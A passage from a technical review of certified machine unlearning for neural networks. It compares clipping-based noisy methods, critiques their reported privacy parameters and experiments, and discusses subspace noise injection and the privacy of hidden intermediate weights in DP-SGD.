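Chien and colleagues compared their method with earlier certified methods on logistic regression, forgetting 100 images in a series of requests at ε = 1. Their method used about 2% as many gradient computations as the earlier methods with batches of 128, and about 10% as many with full gradients. Accuracy was similar, at about 90% for telling handwritten 3s from 8s and 98% for telling cats from ships using features from a pretrained network.

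### Clipping instead of convexity

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues wanted a certificate that holds for any loss. Their method, from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, makes no assumption about how the original model was trained. The engineer first shortens the weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer, then takes K noisy steps on the retained data:

$$\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} - \eta\big(\Pi_{C_1}(g_k) + \lambda\theta_{k-1}\big) + \sigma\xi_k.$$

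Here g_k is the average gradient of a mini-batch, Π_{C₁} shortens it to length C₁ if it is longer, and λ sets how strongly each step pulls the weights toward zero. Clipping the average is enough because the retained records don't need protection, whereas DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient separately. After these steps, the engineer fine-tunes on the retained data without noise or clipping, which cannot weaken the certificate because fine-tuning doesn't use the forget set.

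Clipping takes over the role of smoothness and convexity. Whatever the loss looks like, two clipped gradients differ by at most 2C₁, so one step changes the distance between two runs from Δ to at most

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)\Delta + 2\eta C_1.$$

The runs start at most 2C₀ apart, and the noise has to hide this distance and everything the gradients might add. For λ = 0, Koloskova and colleagues proved that the following noise is enough for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability when ε < 3 ln(1/δ):

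$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 K}\,(C_0 + \eta C_1 K)^2.$$

The noise per step is smallest at K = C₀/(ηC₁). At that K, the variances of the K draws add up to 36C₀² ln(1/δ)/ε², over four times the variance needed to hide the same clipped weights with a single draw. The method's possible advantage is that gradient steps between the draws can repair some of the damage from the noise. A positive λ makes the effect of C₀ fade exponentially, but also pulls useful weights toward zero.

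A variant clips the weights themselves at every step. Each step then multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1, so the number of steps needed to reach a given δ grows only with ln(1/δ). Mu and Klabjan consider it an advantage that the clipping approach needs neither smoothness nor convexity.

### How much the experiments saved

The main test removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a small network with about 20,000 weights. The table shows how many passes over the data each method needed to reach a given test accuracy.

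| Accuracy | Retraining | One draw of noise, then fine-tuning | Clipped gradients with noise | Clipped weights with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The savings shrink as the target rises. With a pretrained ResNet-18 in which only three new layers were trained and unlearned, reaching 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 took 32 passes instead of 34. Starting from a DP-SGD model was far worse, with accuracy never exceeding 20% in 50 passes, even with a smaller forget set and ε = 50.

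Koloskova and colleagues report ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for their tests, but the noise they list for the clipped-gradient method is too small to achieve this. One setting for the pretrained network on CIFAR-10 takes a single step with C₀ = 0.01, C₁ = 10, η = 0.001, λ = 10 and σ = 0.0281. Before the noise is added, two models can be up to 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.0398 apart, or about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise. By the exact relation for Gaussian noise, this gives ε ≈ 6.6, and ε = 1 would require about five times as much noise. In the settings for the other networks, too, the noise limits the KL divergence to 1 nat instead of limiting ε to 1. They did use enough noise for ε = 1 in the method that adds noise only once, so the comparison between the two methods is uneven.

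The certificate can also be criticized for its choice of reference model, which is a retrained model after the same clipping and noise rather than the retrained model itself. Heavy clipping can satisfy this comparison by destroying both models, much as an unlearner that always returns all-zero weights would. One setting for the small network clips the weights to a length of 0.1 and then adds ten draws of noise with σ = 0.089. The combined noise has a length of about 40, or 400 times that of the clipped weights, so fine-tuning starts from nearly random weights.

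### Why a worst-case certificate limits the savings

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a general argument for why such savings are limited. The clipping method's certificate holds for any two starting models, including an untrained one. If unlearning and fine-tuning a trained network misses the target accuracy 5% of the time, then at ε = 1 the same steps applied to random weights miss it at most 2.718 × 5%, or about 14%, of the time. Those steps would therefore train a network from scratch almost as reliably, so the method cannot be both dependably accurate and much faster than the best form of retraining.

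The argument assumes that accepting a slightly higher failure rate would not make retraining much faster. It also doesn't work when ε is large. At ε = 6.6, the upper bound on the failure rate is far above 100%, so some of the savings in the experiments may come from information left in the trained weights.

Unlearning only has to hide the difference between a model trained on all the data and one trained on the retained data, so it does not need to protect against arbitrary starting points. Stability suggests that these two models are much closer together than 2C₀. Dolgova and Stich therefore replace 2C₀ with a smaller distance Δ, chosen so that the models are farther apart than Δ only with a small probability ρ. For convex losses, the stability theorems give such a Δ. For the deep networks in their tests, they estimated Δ by training ten pairs of networks with shared seeds. In each pair,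 one network was trained on the full data and the other on data with the forget set replaced by retained records.

This makes the certificate conditional on a measurement. If all ten pairs stay within some distance, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of pairs exceed it. Showing by the same method that the failure probability is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 pairs. A different kind of deletion request also needs a new estimate of Δ. If the estimate later turns out to be too low, the engineer can calculate the weaker guarantee for the existing model without unlearning again.

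### Noise in one block of weights at a time

A smaller distance reduces the noise, but the noise can still ruin the network. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, fell from 88% to below 20% during noisy unlearning and did not recover in 300 steps of fine-tuning. Dolgova and Stich proved that, within this type of analysis, the noise per step cannot go below a certain level, however many steps the engineer takes. Since every weight receives noise, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights, while clipping limits the length of the gradient.

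Their remedy is to divide the space of weights into k perpendicular blocks, chosen at random within each layer. The engineer applies the noisy, clipped updates to one block at a time, keeping the others fixed, and then fine-tunes the whole network. With equal blocks, the distance to hide within each block and the clipping limits are typically smaller by a factor of √k. Each block is allowed 1/k of the total Rényi divergence, so the blocks together satisfy the original certificate. These changes cancel, so the noise per coordinate stays the same.

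Every block eventually receives its full share of noise, but each step disturbs only a fraction 1/k of the directions, and later gradient steps can compensate for the damage. In tests that used the same estimate of Δ for both methods, accuracy fell less during unlearning and recovered better with blocks than without them. The number of blocks (two, four or ten) made little difference.

When forgetting one whole class of CIFAR-10, the block method reached a test accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining. It classified 96.2% of the retained images correctly, compared with 100%, and took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. Several methods without certificates were more accurate, and some of them also misclassified every forgotten image. The 0.85 minutes do not include the time to train the pairs used to estimate Δ, and a company would have to spread that time over many similar requests.

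Sarmasarkar and colleagues found another sign that the clipping analysis is pessimistic. Their audit measured lower bounds on ε that were closer to the certified values for a method that adds noise once at the end than for the variant that clips the weights at every step. They attribute this gap to the clipping method spreading its noise over many steps, though a weak attack could also produce it.

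### When hidden steps add no privacy

The clipping proofs don't need convexity because the noise is large enough to cover the biggest change a clipped gradient could cause. For DP-SGD, researchers had hoped to prove a stronger privacy guarantee without adding more noise, since its accountant includes the privacy loss from intermediate weights even if they are never published. Attacks on the final weights of ordinary networks had also revealed less than the accountant's bound allows, so some researchers conjectured that hiding the intermediate weights improves privacy for nonconvex losses too.

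Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, proved that hiding the intermediate weights does not always improve privacy when the loss is nonconvex. The proof constructs a loss whose gradient carries information forward from step to step. An attacker who saw every step would calculate how strongly each one suggests that the record was in the data, and add up the results. With this loss, each update adds the newest evidence to a running total stored in the weights, so the final weights reveal as much as the whole sequence. In simulated attacks on the final weights, the measured privacy loss matched the privacy accountant's bound.

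The result shows that any proof of a benefit from hidden steps must assume something about the loss or restrict the updates. Hidden steps may still help in practice, because nobody would train a real network with this loss.

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) independently found that hiding the steps brings no benefit when the batches are large enough relative to the noise. Its experiments suggest that hiding them can help when batches are small, a case it criticizes Annamalai's analysis for overlooking. Even then, the privacy loss from a record levels off above zero, much as the divergence in the one-weight example does at 10.5 nats for c = 1.1. For a convex loss, the privacy loss would keep falling toward zero.

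Chien and colleagues report that they have since extended the privacy analysis of projected noisy SGD beyond convex losses in a separate paper. They say it is still unclear whether the extension works for unlearning.
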